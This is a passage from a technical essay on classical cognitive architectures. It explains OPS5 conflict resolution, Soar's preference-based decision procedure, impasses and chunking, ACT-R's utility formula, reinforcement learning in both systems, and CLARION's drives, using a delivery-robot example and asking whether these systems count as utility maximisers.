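2. One task is to deliver a parcel.
3. The robot is at a road, and the road is busy.
4. The battery is low.

| Rule | Conditions | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|
| *Warn* | the task is to deliver; the battery is low | 2 and 4 (already fired) |
| *Charge* | the task is to stay charged; the battery is low | 1 and 4 |
| *Press button* | the task is to deliver; the robot is at a busy road | 2 and 3 |
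| *Cross* | the task is to deliver; the robot is at a road | 2 and 3 |
| *Wait* | the task is to deliver | 2 |

Under LEX, refraction removes *Warn*. The newest fact matched is 4 for *Charge*, 3 for *Press button* and *Cross*, and 2 for *Wait*, so *Charge* fires. Under MEA, refraction also removes *Warn*, but *Charge* is eliminated next because its first condition matches fact 1, while the first conditions of the other rules match fact 2. *Wait* then loses on recency because it has no further facts to compare. *Press button* and *Cross* match the same facts, but *Press button* also tests whether the road is busy, so it wins on specificity.

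The two strategies choose different actions for the same robot, and neither weighs how bad a flat battery would be against how bad a late parcel would. The order in which facts arrive can also change the choice. If the robot had noticed its battery before it reached the road, facts 3 and 4 would swap numbers and LEX would choose *Press button*, even though the battery and the road would be the same.

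Each test has a practical purpose. Refraction stops a rule from firing endlessly on the same facts. Recency, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution* notes, gives the search a depth-first bias, so the system tends to follow up what it has just done before returning to older facts. Specificity lets a programmer add a rule for a special case and expect it to override the general one. If charging matters more than delivering, the programmer has to build that priority into the conditions and the order of events, because OPS5 has no other way to represent it.

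### Soar: from competing rules to competing operators

Early versions of Soar ran on a modified copy of OPS5. *SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) explains that the modified version kept refraction and dropped OPS5's other tests. All matching rules fire in parallel, and Soar chooses between operators rather than rules.

In OPS5, a rule for crossing the road combines the conditions for crossing with the action. Soar uses separate rules to propose, evaluate and apply an operator, so a programmer can add a reason against crossing without changing the rule that proposes crossing. Laird describes these rules as units of knowledge that contribute to a decision, rather than as alternative actions.

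Rules express their recommendations as *preferences*. The Soar manual defines these types:

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| acceptable | the operator is a candidate |
| require | the agent must select this operator to achieve the goal |
| prohibit | the agent cannot achieve the goal if it selects this operator |
| reject | the operator is not a candidate |
| better, worse | one operator ranks above or below another |
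| best | the operator beats any rival that is not also best |
| worst | select the operator only if there is no alternative |
| indifferent | the operator is as good a choice as another, or as the alternatives in general |

Soar fires rules until no new ones match, and only then chooses an operator. A preference lasts only as long as the rule that posted it still matches, so a preference against crossing in heavy traffic disappears when the traffic clears. Soar also rechecks the preferences while applying an operator, and drops that operator immediately if they now favour another.

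### The decision procedure

Soar processes the preferences in eight steps, which are the same for every agent and every task.

1. *Require.* If exactly one operator has a require preference and no rule prohibits it, it wins. If there are several such operators, or a rule prohibits the only one, the result is a constraint-failure impasse.
2. *Acceptable.* Collect all the operators with an acceptable preference.
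3. *Prohibit.* Remove those with a prohibit preference.
4. *Reject.* Remove those with a reject preference. If one candidate is left, it wins. If none is left, the result is a no-change impasse.
5. *Better and worse.* Remove every candidate that is worse than another candidate. If one is left, it wins. If none is left, the result is a conflict impasse.
6. *Best.* If any remaining candidates are best, remove the others. A single survivor wins.
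7. *Worst.* Remove the candidates marked worst, unless all of them are. A single survivor wins.
8. *Indifferent.* If the remaining candidates are all mutually indifferent, pick one. Otherwise, the result is a tie impasse.

The pick in step 8 is random, but rules can bias it by attaching numbers to operators, including numbers learned from reward. According to Soar's *cmd decide* page, the default method is softmax, which makes operators with higher numbers more likely to be picked.

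An operator marked best still loses if another candidate is better than it, because step 5 comes before step 6. This is counterintuitive, according to the manual, but it lets a direct comparison of two operators override a general recommendation of one. A require preference also overrides a reject preference, because Soar never reaches step 4 once an operator is required. A required operator is selected unless a rule prohibits it or another operator is also required. Either case causes an impasse.

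### A tie between charging and delivering

Suppose the delivery robot runs a Soar program. It is carrying a parcel for a house on its side of the street and has another errand on the far side. Its battery is at 15 per cent and traffic is heavy. Proposal rules make four operators acceptable: *charge*, *deliver*, *wait* and *cross the road*. Another rule prohibits *cross the road* in heavy traffic, and another marks *wait* as worst whenever there is work to do.

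| Step | What happens | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Require | no operator has this preference | not yet collected |
| Acceptable | Soar collects all four operators | charge, deliver, wait, cross the road |
| Prohibit | *cross the road* drops out | charge, deliver, wait |
| Reject, better and worse, best | no preferences of these types | charge, deliver, wait |
| Worst | *wait* drops out | charge, deliver |
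| Indifferent | no preference makes the two indifferent | tie impasse |

The robot has rules that disfavour crossing and waiting, but none that ranks charging above delivering or the reverse. One more rule would decide between them, such as one that makes *charge* better than *deliver* whenever the battery is below 20 per cent. Step 5 would then remove *deliver*, step 7 would remove *wait*, and the robot would charge.

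A rule that marked *charge* and *deliver* as indifferent would also end the tie, because Soar would then pick between them at random. Soar's *Planning and Learning*, part of a tutorial for programmers, advises against this unless the programmer knows neither operator is better. If nobody knows which is better, the programmer should leave the tie in place so the agent can work it out.

### A cycle that ends in conflict

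Suppose three rules compare the robot's options. *Charge* is better than *deliver* because the battery is low, *deliver* is better than *wait* because a customer is expecting the parcel, and *wait* is better than *charge* because another robot is using the charger. Each rule is sensible, and three programmers could have written them independently.

At step 5, Soar eliminates *deliver* because it is worse than *charge*, *wait* because it is worse than *deliver*, and *charge* because it is worse than *wait*. No candidates remain, so Soar declares a conflict impasse over all three.

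This happens only because heavy traffic has already ruled out the fourth operator, *cross the road*. On a quiet street, it would be the only candidate not worse than another, so it would win at step 5. An operator that no rule has compared with anything can therefore beat three operators that the rules rank in a circle. That may be reasonable if the fourth operator is harmless, but the procedure doesn't check whether it is.

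Soar has handled such cycles in different ways over the years. In the 1987 version, "better" was transitive, so Soar would have inferred from the first two comparisons that *charge* was better than *wait*. That contradicts the third comparison, and Soar would have declared a conflict. The source code of Soar (2012) contains the current version of step 5 alongside a disabled older one. The older version looked only for pairs of operators that were each better than the other. It would have found no such pair in the robot's cycle, removed all three operators and returned an empty list, as if no rule had proposed anything.

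### Substates

Soar responds to any impasse by creating a *substate*, a new problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. The substate describes what went wrong, including the operators Soar could not choose between, and contains a link to the original situation. Soar then proposes, selects and applies operators in the substate as it does anywhere else. These operators can search long-term memory, simulate an action or ask a person for advice. If Soar reaches another impasse in the substate, it creates another substate below it.

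Laird points out that many other AI systems choose at random or stop when their knowledge runs out. Soar instead treats the gap as another problem to solve, but this can still fail if the agent has nothing useful to do in the substate. Soar 4 therefore came with default rules for each type of impasse, described in Laird's *Soar User's Manual* (1986). Some of these rules reject an earlier choice and others start a search, but any more specific knowledge overrides them.

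A conflict is harder to resolve than a tie. Any preference that separates the tied operators will break a tie. Another "better" preference can't end the robot's cycle, because step 5 would still remove every operator that is worse than some other. The substate has to require one operator or exclude some. If it excludes *wait*, *charge* wins because it is better than *deliver*. If it excludes *charge*, *deliver* wins, and if it excludes *deliver*, *wait* wins. The three comparisons don't determine which to exclude, so the robot needs other information, such as how long the charger will be busy.

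### Look-ahead search

A common way to break a tie is to try out the options internally. The Soar tutorial describes a general set of rules for this, which work as follows:

1. Choose one of the tied operators to evaluate. The order is random unless the programmer supplies some guidance.
2. Copy the current state into a further substate.
3. Apply a copy of the operator to the copied state.
4. Evaluate the result. If no evaluation is possible yet, continue from there with further operators.
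5. Turn the evaluation into a preference for the original operator. Success becomes *best* and failure becomes *reject*.

Suppose the robot, tied between charging and delivering, evaluates *deliver* first. In the simulation the battery dies halfway to the house, so *deliver* gets a reject preference. Only *charge* and *wait* are left, and *wait* is still marked worst, so the robot charges. Soar deletes the substate as soon as the tie breaks, so the robot never evaluates *charge*.

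If it evaluates *charge* first, the simulated robot ends up with a full battery and an undelivered parcel, which is neither success nor failure. The simulation continues until the robot delivers the parcel, and *charge* then gets a best preference. The choice is the same in both cases.

With a slightly fuller battery, the order of evaluation would matter. Delivering at once would barely succeed and charging first would also succeed, so whichever operator the robot evaluated first would be marked best and selected. This is satisficing, because the robot stops searching when it finds an operator that leads to success, without checking whether another would be safer or quicker.

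The simulation also depends on the programmer, who has to write rules that predict what each action does in the world. These predictions can be wrong, particularly about places the agent can't see.

An evaluation can also be a number, such as one based on comparing the value of each side's pieces in chess. Soar then ranks the states its actions lead to, so look-ahead is the part of this design that most resembles an expected-utility maximiser. But the programmer has to supply the scoring rule, the standard rules do not weight results by probability, and the evaluations disappear when the substate ends.

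### Chunking

When a substate ends, Soar keeps its result and, if learning is switched on, a new rule. Soar creates the rule by a process called *chunking*. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find the facts in the original situation that led to the result. Those facts become the rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces the names of particular objects with variables so that the rule can apply in other situations.

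The robot might learn a rule from the simulated failure that rejects *deliver* whenever the battery is below a certain level and the house is beyond a certain distance. The next time both conditions hold, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse. If the customer had walked up and taken the parcel while the robot was still deliberating, the impasse would also have ended, but Soar would have learned nothing because the substate had produced no answer.

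A chunk can be wrong even if the reasoning behind it was right. The tutorial's example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber any missionaries on the same bank. With two of each on the right bank, the program simulates sending one missionary across alone. That leaves one missionary with two cannibals, which is a failure. Soar then learns to reject any operator that moves one missionary to the left from this position. The rule also blocks the safe move of sending one missionary and one cannibal together, and the program may stop before solving the puzzle.

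The error came from how the programmer described the moves. The rules that applied a move did not test how many kinds of passenger the move involved, so chunking had no such test to copy. With that test added, the program solves the puzzle, and after learning, it does so in the fewest possible moves.

Chunking can also preserve a poor rule of thumb. When learning is off, a score that counts the people on the far bank helps the program find a solution much faster. When learning is on, the same score makes performance worse, because it is sometimes misleading and Soar stores the bad choices along with the good ones. An agent that replaces deliberation with rules acts faster, but it no longer repeats the reasoning that might have revealed a mistake.

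### Soar's preferences and the utility axioms

The completeness axiom requires an agent either to rank any two options or to be indifferent between them. Soar's preferences often do neither, by design. Newell and colleagues adopted the principle that stating a preference takes positive knowledge, so if no rule compares *charge* with *deliver*, Soar does not treat them as equally good. A utility function cannot distinguish a missing comparison from indifference, because it must give the two options either different numbers, which ranks them, or the same number, which makes them equal.

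Transitivity is not guaranteed either, because Soar, according to its current manual, draws no transitive conclusions from its preferences. Suppose the only comparisons are that *charge* is better than *deliver* and *deliver* is better than *wait*, and that another rule rejects *deliver* because the customer has gone out. The remaining candidates, *charge* and *wait*, then tie because no rule compares them directly. The 1987 version would have inferred that *charge* was better than *wait* and selected it.

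Preferences can also contradict each other, as when one rule ranks *charge* above *deliver* and another ranks *deliver* above *charge*. Newell and colleagues accepted this as a consequence of letting rules fire independently, without checking their preferences against each other. No utility function can rank each of two options above the other, but Soar can keep both preferences while it resolves the conflict.

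OPS5 does better on these two axioms. At any moment, LEX gives a complete and transitive ranking of all the instantiations that have not yet fired, apart from exact ties. But it ranks them by the age of facts and the length of conditions, not by what would be good for the robot, so such a ranking is not evidence that a system values anything.

Deliberation protects a Soar agent from inconsistent preferences only if the inconsistency appears within a single decision. The robot's cycle causes an impasse when *charge*, *deliver* and *wait* are all available. If only two are available at a time, the robot charges rather than delivers, delivers rather than waits, and waits rather than charges. These choices form a cycle, but Soar reaches no impasse. A trader who offered such an agent one swap at a time could in principle use it as a money pump, unless the agent had rules for remembering and comparing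 its past choices.

However, Soar's preferences are only partly comparable to those in the axioms, because they rank operators in one situation rather than outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. A robot that prefers charging when its battery is at 15 per cent and delivering when it is at 90 per cent is not inconsistent, since it may have the same goal in both cases, to get the parcel to the customer. Many of Soar's preferences are advice on how to search. For the eight puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a board, Newell and colleagues used one rule that marks undoing the last move as worst and another that favours moving a tile to its final place, though they note that the second is sometimes wrong. Neither rule ranks arrangements of tiles except as steps towards the solution.

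The axioms of continuity and independence don't apply to symbolic preferences. Such a preference can rank *charge* above *deliver*, but it can't specify how much better *charge* is or rank a sure delivery against a 50 per cent chance of two deliveries.

A Soar agent can therefore have gaps in its preferences and still make choices that fit a utility function over outcomes. For example, a robot might have no rules for comparing operators, so that every choice between two or more candidates produces a tie. It breaks each tie by simulating all the candidates and scoring the states they lead to. If its simulations are accurate and the scoring rule never changes, it always picks the action that leads to the highest-scoring state. Its choices can then be represented as maximising a utility function over those states, even though its stored preferences are as incomplete as they could be.

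## Numerical utilities in ACT-R and Soar

The tie that stopped the delivery robot in Soar would not have stopped it in ACT-R, which gives every rule a number and fires the matching rule with the highest number. For years, ACT-R calculated that number by multiplying a probability by a value and subtracting a cost, which is very close to an expected utility. Later versions of Soar also use numbers, which they learn from reward. These mechanisms are the best evidence for calling a classical architecture a utility maximiser. The strength of that evidence depends on what the numbers measure and how strictly the architecture follows them.

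### The formula U = PG − C

The R in ACT-R stands for "rational". Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, traces the idea to 1990, when Anderson began asking how memory and problem solving would work if evolution had made them close to optimal. In ACT-R 5.0, each matching rule *i* has the utility

Uᵢ = PᵢG − Cᵢ,

where *P* is the estimated probability that the agent will achieve its current goal if it fires the rule, *G* is the value of that goal, and *C* is the expected cost of achieving it. The unit is usually seconds, so *G* is roughly the time the goal is worth.

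Suppose an agent needs a phone number. Rule 1 looks it up, which is reliable but slow, and rule 2 tries to recall it.

| Rule | P | C | U when G = 20 | U when G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: look it up | 0.9 | 5 | 18 − 5 = **13** | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| 2: recall it | 0.6 | 1 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 6 − 1 = **5** |

The agent looks the number up if the goal is worth 20 and relies on memory if it is worth 10. The choice switches at a value of about 13.3, where an extra 0.3 chance of success is worth 4 seconds.

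*G* also determines when the agent gives up. *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R* (Rudin and Duek, 2015) describes a version from the late 1990s that abandons a goal if no matching rule has a positive utility. With these two rules, that happens when *G* falls below about 1.7. The same version values a subgoal at rG − b, where *r* is the chance of achieving the main goal once the subgoal is complete and *b* is the time that will still take, so a subgoal is never worth more than the goal it serves. If the main goal is worth 18, *r* is 2/3 and *b* is 3, the subgoal is worth 9. With the same *r* and *b* at each level, a further subgoal is worth 3 and the next is worth −1, so the agent would not pursue that last one.

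### An expected utility with two outcomes

Belavkin (2005), in *Modelling the Paradoxes of Decision–Making*, shows how the formula follows from expected utility. Suppose firing a rule leads either to success, with utility Uₛ, or to failure, with utility U_f. Then

EU = P·Uₛ + (1 − P)·U_f = P·(Uₛ − U_f) + U_f.

If failure has utility −*C* and success is worth *G* more than failure, a rule is a lottery that yields *G* − *C* with probability *P* and −*C* otherwise. Its expected utility is *PG* − *C*. An architecture that stores these quantities and picks the rule with the highest expected utility comes close to being an explicit maximiser.

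But the formula counts only success or failure at the current goal and the time spent. Two rules that deliver a parcel equally quickly and reliably have the same utility, even if one of them also knocks over a vase. Events after the delivery don't count either. Because *G* is the same for all the competing rules, the formula can compare ways of reaching a goal but not one goal with another. Whitehill notes that ACT-R had no theory of how an agent handles conflicting goals, or of how an important goal interrupts a lesser one.

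### Noise in the choice

ACT-R adds random noise to the utilities on every cycle, so the best rule does not always fire. The probability of choosing rule *i* is

Pr(i) = e^(Uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/t),

where the sum covers all the matching rules and *t* sets the amount of noise. This is the softmax rule. Anderson and colleagues typically set *t* to about 0.5. At that setting, the agent in the example looks the number up 98 per cent of the time when *G* is 20 and 12 per cent of the time when *G* is 10.

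The agent learns *P* and *C* from experience. *P* is the share of past uses of the rule that ended in success, and *C* is the average time those uses took. *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R* (Fu and Anderson, 2004) gives an example in which a rule starts with an assumed record of one success, one failure and 0.5 seconds of effort. *P* is then 0.5 and *C* is 0.25, so with *G* at 20 the utility is 9.75. If the rule now leads to success in 0.1 seconds, *P* rises to 2/3, *C* falls to 0.2 and the utility rises to 13.13. If it instead leads to failure in the same time, the utility falls to about 6.5.

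### The button experiment

In a 1964 experiment led by M. P. Friedman, people repeatedly guessed which of two lights would come on by pressing one of two buttons. In one condition, one button was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Anderson and colleagues modelled this with two rules, one for each button, which started with the same *P* and *C*. They estimated only the ratio of *G* to *t*, at 2.25. With enough experience, the two values of *P* approach 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of pressing the better button approaches

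1 / (1 + e^(−(0.9 − 0.1) × 2.25)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)) ≈ 0.86.

The model is then right 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 of the time, or about 79 per cent. An agent that always pressed the better button would be right 90 per cent of the time. The model's estimates are good enough to identify the better button, but because of the noise it makes 11 fewer correct guesses in every hundred. People did worse than the model. According to Fu and Anderson's figures, they pressed the better button 79 per cent of the time in the last 12 of 48 trials, which gives a success rate of about 73 per cent.

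Noise is useful because an agent that always fires its best rule may not find out that another has become better. But that can't justify people's choices in this experiment. They learned nothing extra by pressing the worse button, because the lights showed them the right answer either way.

How far the model falls short of maximising depends almost entirely on the ratio of *G* to *t*. With *G* at 20 and *t* at 0.5, it would eventually press the better button almost every time. Rudin and Duek reproduce an earlier model of the same experiment. That model assumed that people already knew the true probabilities, and it needed a ratio of only 1.54.

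The same notes cover a 1963 experiment in which some people received 10 cents for each correct guess and others received nothing. With *t* fixed at 1, the modellers estimated *G* at 4.66 for the paid group and 2.86 for the unpaid group. For a button that is right 80 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that the paid group would choose it on 94 per cent of trials and the unpaid group on 85 per cent. The actual figures were 95 and 87 per cent.

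The formula can therefore describe how people move closer to maximising when more is at stake. But Fu and Anderson find it awkward to explain the effect by changing *G*, which is not supposed to be directly under strategic control. And because modellers choose the value of *G* afterwards to fit the data, the fit is weak evidence that people calculate PG − C.

### The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

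Belavkin argues that because ACT-R uses expected utility, it has the same trouble as expected utility theory in explaining how people choose. ACT-R's noise does not help with Allais's problem. In the hundred-ticket lottery, most people take the 2,400-dollar option in the first choice and reject it in the second, although the difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both. Softmax depends only on such differences, so a model whose rules had these utilities would pick the 2,400-dollar option equally often in both choices. Noise could make its choices inconsistent from one trial to the next, but the model could not take that option most of the time in the first choice and reject it most of the time in the second.

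Belavkin discusses two simpler choices under Allais's name. About 80 per cent of people prefer a sure 100 dollars to a one in three chance of 300. When the sums are losses, about 80 per cent prefer a one in three chance of losing 300 dollars to a sure loss of 100. Unlike Allais's original problem, these choices fit a utility function, one in which each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. But if the utilities in ACT-R are dollar amounts, the two options in each pair have the same expected utility, and the model picks each half the time.

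Belavkin's remedy is to draw one outcome at random from each rule's record and choose the rule with the better draw. A one in three chance of 300 dollars yields nothing in two draws out of three, so the sure 100 is chosen two times out of three. When the sums are losses, the risky option is chosen two times out of three, because it loses nothing in that share of draws. Both predictions are in the right direction but below 80 per cent.

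Other results fit less well. Belavkin (2006), in *Towards a Theory of Decision–Making without Paradoxes*, cites two studies that offered people a choice between a one in four chance of 1,000 dollars and a sure 240 dollars. In one study 16 per cent took the gamble, and in the other 38 per cent did. Random draws would give 25 per cent in both.

In the Ellsberg paradox, people tend to prefer a lottery that pays 100 dollars with a probability of one half to one that pays 100 dollars with an unknown probability. With the starting values that Anderson and colleagues used for the button experiment, an ACT-R rule that has never fired has a *P* of 0.5, and so does a rule that has succeeded 50 times in 100. If the two rules have equal costs, they have equal utilities, and the difference in evidence affects only how quickly *P* will change in future.

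In a 2006 talk, Belavkin suggested handling such problems with symbolic rules that compare the options feature by feature, including a rule that favours known odds. In a choice between a one in three chance of 300 dollars and a sure 100 dollars, the gamble has the larger prize, the sure sum has the better odds of winning and of avoiding failure, and the two tie on the payoff from failure. A model that picks one of these four features at random, and tosses a coin if the options tie on it, chooses the gamble with probability ¼ × (1 + 0 + 0 + ½), or about 38 per cent.

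Belavkin suggests that learned numbers suit problems solved by trial and error, while symbolic rules may suit problems where the probabilities are given. If so, PG − C would not affect the choices between explicit lotteries that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe.

### From success and failure to reward

The old formula recognised only success and failure, which is too crude for some tasks. Fu and Anderson give the example of a doctor choosing between three treatments whose effects vary from patient to patient. No single result counts as success, but some are better than others. They replaced *P*, *G* and *C* with a single predicted reward for each rule, which ACT-R adjusts whenever the actual reward differs.

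Their method passes credit back from each rule to the one before it, so a reward can take many repetitions to reach an early decision. ACT-R 6 uses a simpler version that updates all the rules that have fired since the last reward. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) gives it as

U(n) = U(n−1) + α·[R(n) − U(n−1)],

where α is the learning rate and *R* is the reward minus the time since the agent selected the rule. Suppose a rule has a utility of 5, α is 0.2, and a reward of 10 arrives 2 seconds after the agent selects the rule. *R* is then 8, and the new utility is 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6. If the same thing keeps happening, the utility rises to 6.08, then to about 6.46, and gradually approaches 8.

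Fu and Anderson's version fitted the button data about as well as the old formula. It also reproduced the choices of people trying to pick the best of three treatments whose results varied randomly.

The change made ACT-R less like an explicit maximiser. Under the old formula, the agent that needed a phone number would switch from looking it up to recalling it as soon as someone lowered *G* from 20 to 10. Suppose instead that it had learned its utilities from a reward of 20 for success and 0 for failure, with each attempt taking as long as the rule's cost. The two utilities would again settle at around 13 and 11. If the reward then fell to 10, the agent would keep favouring rule 1 until experience had lowered that rule's utility. At a learning rate of 0.2, two average attempts would bring it below 11.

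*Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) describes a rule's utility in the later version of ACT-R as a summary of the rewards that have followed from selecting that rule. This version stores no separate estimates of the probability or value of success. It is therefore a reward-trained agent. Past rewards influence its choices, but it does not calculate what will happen next.

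### Reinforcement learning in Soar

Soar attaches its numbers to operators, and they have less influence on decisions than ACT-R's. Nason and Laird explain in *Soar-RL* that Soar considers them only if the symbolic preferences do not determine a single best choice. If a rule ranks *charge* above *deliver* when the battery is low, no amount of reward for past deliveries will change that choice.

The programmer writes special rules that each attach a number to an operator in certain situations. Soar adds up the numbers from all the matching rules to get the operator's *Q-value*, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from selecting it, with later rewards counting for less. The default update is

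δ = α·[r + γ·Q(next) − Q(current)],

where *r* is the reward, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on the future. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two rules contribute 2.3 and −1 to an operator, so its Q-value is 1.3. The agent selects it, receives a reward of 1, and then selects an operator with a Q-value of 0.5. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.9,

δ = 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045.

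Soar divides this equally between the two rules, whose numbers become 2.3225 and −0.9775.

Nason and Laird tested the method in Eaters, a game in which an agent moves around a board eating food. The agent received 10 points for a bonus food, 5 for a normal food and nothing for an empty square. After training, its values for moving to the three types of square were 50.12, 29.38 and 5.66. These exceed the rewards because they include points the agent expects to collect later.

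They also built an agent that learned nothing and had only hand-written symbolic preferences for bonus food over normal food and normal food over empty squares. It performed identically to the learning agent. An observer could describe either as maximising points, but only the learning agent had numerical preferences.

A second learning agent, which also considered the squares it could reach on its next move, did slightly better than both. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, learning was much faster when Nason and Laird added a symbolic preference against undoing the last move. Both results support using the two kinds of preference together, as Soar's designers intended.

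In small, well-described problems, this kind of learning can bring an agent close to the behaviour that earns the most expected reward, and so close to being a representable maximiser of that reward. But the programmer chooses the reward. Soar reads it from a part of working memory called the *reward-link*, which is empty until the agent's rules put a number there. Soar uses even a reward from the environment only if a rule copies it there.

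The standard mechanism has no built-in intrinsic reward, such as a reward for learning something or for staying switched on. Nason and Laird listed internal rewards that apply to any task as a topic for future research. Laird later mentioned that an architecture could compute intrinsic reward, but a programmer using the mechanism described in Soar's manual would still have to supply it.

### What the numbers belong to

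A utility function over outcomes gives two actions the same value if they are certain to lead to the same outcome. ACT-R's rule utilities do not work this way, as its method of creating new rules shows. When two rules fire in succession, ACT-R can combine them into one that has the same effect in less time. If only outcomes mattered, the agent should prefer the combined rule immediately, but an ACT-R agent does not.

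Instead, the combined rule in ACT-R 5.0 starts with a *P* of 0. Each time ACT-R creates the same rule again, it moves this value 5 per cent of the way towards the *P* of the first original rule. If that is 0.9, the new rule has a *P* of 0.045 after one repetition and needs about 14 repetitions to get halfway. During that time, the agent usually keeps using the slower pair of rules. This slow start makes sense for a new rule that might be faulty, but it means that *P* depends on the rule's history as well as on what the rule achieves.

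In ACT-R, a rule for answering the door has the same utility whether the visitor is a friend or a burglar, unless the rule's conditions distinguish them. Soar can make finer distinctions because it adds up values from several rules, each of which may test different features of the situation. But its Q-values still estimate the future reward from selecting an operator, not how good the resulting state of the world is apart from that reward.

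*G*, the value of the goal in PG − C, comes from outside the agent. Nason and Laird say that the programmer sets it, and in models of people, researchers usually estimate it from the data. The agent learns how likely a rule is to achieve the goal and how long that will take, but this learning does not change *G*. The later, reward-based equation has no *G*, but someone still has to decide which events produce a reward and how large each reward is.

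### The separation of data from metadata

Laird divides the information in ACT-R and Soar into *agent data* and *metadata*. Agent data includes the facts, goals and rules that the agent reasons with. Metadata is information about those data, such as how recently the agent used a memory or how useful a rule has been. Learned utilities are metadata. The architecture updates them as a side effect of its other processing and does not place them in working memory, so no rule can test or directly change them.

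The phone-number agent can therefore choose rule 1 because the rule's utility is 13. But the agent has no access to this number, so it can't report it, question it, use it in a plan or reason about protecting it from change. The utilities guide its behaviour roughly as a habit guides a person's.

An agent can learn about its utilities indirectly by observing which rules it tends to choose, much as it can judge the strength of a memory by how quickly it retrieves that memory. It can also influence its utilities by seeking out or avoiding experiences that bring reward.

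Soar has a more direct route, because the agent's rules can write to the reward-link in working memory, even though Laird's scheme classes reward as neither agent data nor metadata. A rule that posted a reward of 100 whenever the robot stood still would teach the robot to stand still. The agent can also receive too much reward by accident, because Soar counts a reward again on every cycle until something removes it. A reward of 1 that stays for five cycles adds up to 5.

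A programmer can also avoid the separation without using learned utilities. A Soar rule may copy a number from working memory into a preference, although Soar will not then adjust that number by reinforcement learning. An agent could therefore calculate each operator's expected utility in a substate, store the results in working memory and use them to choose. This agent would explicitly maximise expected utility, and its rules could read every number in the calculation.

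Laird asks whether the separation is necessary. Letting rules read metadata might be useful. For example, an agent could use the strength of a memory to judge how far to trust it, though the agent would need to know or learn what the numbers meant. Laird is more wary of letting rules change metadata, because this would interfere with the processes that maintain it.

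## Drives and motives in hybrid architectures

In ACT-R, someone had to give the phone-number agent the goal of finding a number and specify how much the number was worth. People also supplied the tasks for GPS, Soar and PRS, either directly or through rules and plans. *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents* (Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, 2014) criticises architectures such as ACT-R for concentrating on higher cognitive functions and neglecting how an agent generates and values its goals. It names CLARION and MicroPsi as two of the few exceptions. Both are hybrid architectures, which combine symbols with neural networks. Both start from drives, which are internal needs whose strength varies with a deficit and with circumstances.

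### Simon on serving several needs at once

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thinking is bound up with emotion and almost always serves several motives, and that computer models of thinking had neither feature. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that most existing programs seemed to have a single top-level goal. He tried to explain how a mind that does only one thing at a time could still meet many needs.

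Part of Simon's answer was a queue, in which a new goal waits until the agent has finished with the current one. No goal can occupy the processor for ever, because the agent stops pursuing it when it succeeds, finds something good enough, or runs out of time or methods. A single goal can also include several requirements. In Simon's example, a gentleman who wants dinner also wants to wear a dinner jacket, use a knife and fork, and eat beef that he obtained legally. Simon saw no need to call one of these the goal and the rest conditions.

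A queue works only if the needs take up a small part of the agent's time and nothing is urgent. Simon added an interrupt system for emergencies. A noticing process runs alongside the current task and can interrupt that task when it detects a loud noise, a bodily need or an alarming memory. Each bodily drive grows stronger the longer the need goes unmet, and interrupts the current task when it reaches a threshold.

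Suppose an animal's thirst rises from 0 by 10 points an hour and its hunger by 4, each interrupts other behaviour at 60, and either is fatal at 100. Thirst interrupts after 6 hours, leaving 4 to find water, and hunger after 15 hours, leaving 10 to find food. If water is usually 5 hours away, the threshold for thirst is too high, and evolution or a designer has to lower it.

Simon identified much of what we call emotion with this interrupt system, and expected the system to interrupt less often with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist can talk and watch the road at the same time. He also expected a strong drive behind the current task to make interruption less likely. But the scheme has no common scale for comparing the value of a drink with that of finishing the task.

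### CLARION's drives

CLARION provides such a scale. It has four subsystems: one selects actions, one reasons with facts, the motivational subsystem contains the drives and goals, and the metacognitive subsystem sets goals and adjusts the other subsystems. Each subsystem has an explicit level, made of symbols and rules, and an implicit level, made of neural networks. Drives are implicit and goals are explicit, so the agent's rules can use the goal "find food" but cannot readily access the hunger behind it.

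CLARION's designers build in a set of primary drives. *Motivation, Microdrives and Microgoals in Mockingbird* (Lynch, 2014) lists six physiological drives, such as food, sleep and avoiding danger, and eleven social ones, such as affiliation, fairness, honour and curiosity. The list also includes dominance and power, so a CLARION agent can seek power for its own sake. Agents can acquire further drives through conditioning or from instructions.

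Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2015), in *Emotion*, give the strength of drive *d* as

ds_d = gain_u × gain_s × gain_d × stimulus_d × deficit_d + baseline_d.

The stimulus measures how relevant the present situation is to the drive, and the deficit measures how much of the agent's need is unmet or how sensitive the agent is to that need. One gain applies to all drives, one to drives of the same type (those that seek rewards or those that avoid punishments), and one to this drive alone. Because the equation multiplies stimulus by deficit, the food drive stays at its baseline both when a hungry agent has no food nearby and when a full agent is surrounded by food.

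That would be a poor design for an animal that has to search for food. The sample settings in a tutorial by Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, correct this by giving the food drive a strength of

0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit),

so that some hunger remains even when there is no food in sight. The sample for affiliation is 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20.

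### How drives vote for goals

Several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time. In the method that Wilson and colleagues prefer, every drive votes for every goal. The strength of goal *g* is

gs_g = Σ_d relevance(d, g) × ds_d,

where the relevance measures how well the goal serves the drive in the present situation. The agent then picks a goal by softmax.

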